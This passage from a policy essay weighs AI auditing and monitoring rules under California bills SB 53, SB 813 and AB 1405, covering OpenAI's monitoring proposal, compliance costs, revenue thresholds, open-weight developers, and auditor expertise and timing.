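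This is compatible with a better motive. A developer that pays for monitoring while its competitors don't is at a disadvantage, and a rule that applies to all of them removes that disadvantage. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI would slow down voluntarily. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who has often criticised OpenAI, mocked its account of its past support for SB 53 but welcomed the proposal. He wrote that policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release, and that it helps when OpenAI tells them so.

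The proposal deserves support even if OpenAI made it partly for its own benefit, because unlike most of the framework duty, it would require an action that someone can check. Legislators can deal with the company's self-interest by deciding for themselves which developers the rule covers and what those developers must report.

### Cost and competition

OpenAI described its new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Levine study is reassuring about the cost of inspections, but fixing an unguarded machine costs much less than monitoring thousands of agents. The best argument for accepting the expense is that the public otherwise bears the risk, though this supports monitoring that catches attacks much more strongly than it supports documents that nobody reads.

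The cost of supervising auditors looks small. The Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If only ten AI companies covered the full $10 million, each would pay $1 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold. The companies would also have to pay for their audits.

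That revenue threshold is the main answer to the worry about incumbents, because it spares start-ups the framework and audit duties, but it can't entirely remove incumbents' advantage. A company with $600 million in revenue has the same duties as one with a hundred times as much, and customers may come to expect audits from companies that the law exempts. The hospital research gives the worry some support, since Angst and colleagues found that smaller hospitals, and those in smaller groups, were more likely to be symbolic adopters, perhaps because they had fewer people to do the work. Exempting small developers from paperwork therefore probably reduces safety only slightly, unless one of them trains a very dangerous model.

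An outside evaluator can join a developer that plans to publish its model's weights, at least when the state laws cover the model. Training such a model takes more than 10^26 operations and an enormous data centre, which some organisation has to run. The evaluator can work there until the weights are released. AI Central, a newsletter, argues that rules of this kind fall hardest on these developers because they have no central organisation for an evaluator to join, but this is unconvincing for models this large. Developers have little control over what people do with a model after its weights are released, which is a reason to examine it more carefully beforehand.

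### Expertise and timing

The Business Software Alliance objects that SB 813 sets no minimum experience for auditors and no test of whether their methods are sound. The state could therefore endorse incompetent auditors. This is a serious risk, since many pipeline and food-plant inspectors have been unable to judge the plans they reviewed. But the law leaves the criteria to the agency, which has until 2028 to write strict ones.

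The trade group, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, would prefer companies to adopt their own risk management programmes and assess their own impacts, using international standards. Both companies would be subject to any stricter system. These tools are useful, but this kind of planning has often failed when nobody outside the organisation checked it. The changes to audit rules in Gujarat are a better answer to weak expertise. Auditors there reported much more truthfully once the rules gave them a reason to, and none of the changes required the regulator to understand the factories better than their owners did.

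The alliance also calls SB 813 premature, because experts haven't agreed on how to audit an AI system. Experts may settle on poor methods if a government endorses some too soon. For example, a hacking test written into law in April 2026 would have been nearly useless by December. SB 813 reduces this risk by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly and consider existing standards.

Rules about who checks a developer should last longer than rules about what a model must score, because an auditor who depends on the developer for next year's fee has the same conflict of interest however capable the models become. Lawmakers can deal with that conflict before there is agreement on the best hacking test. The present timetable is slow. Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, and California's register of auditors opens a year later.
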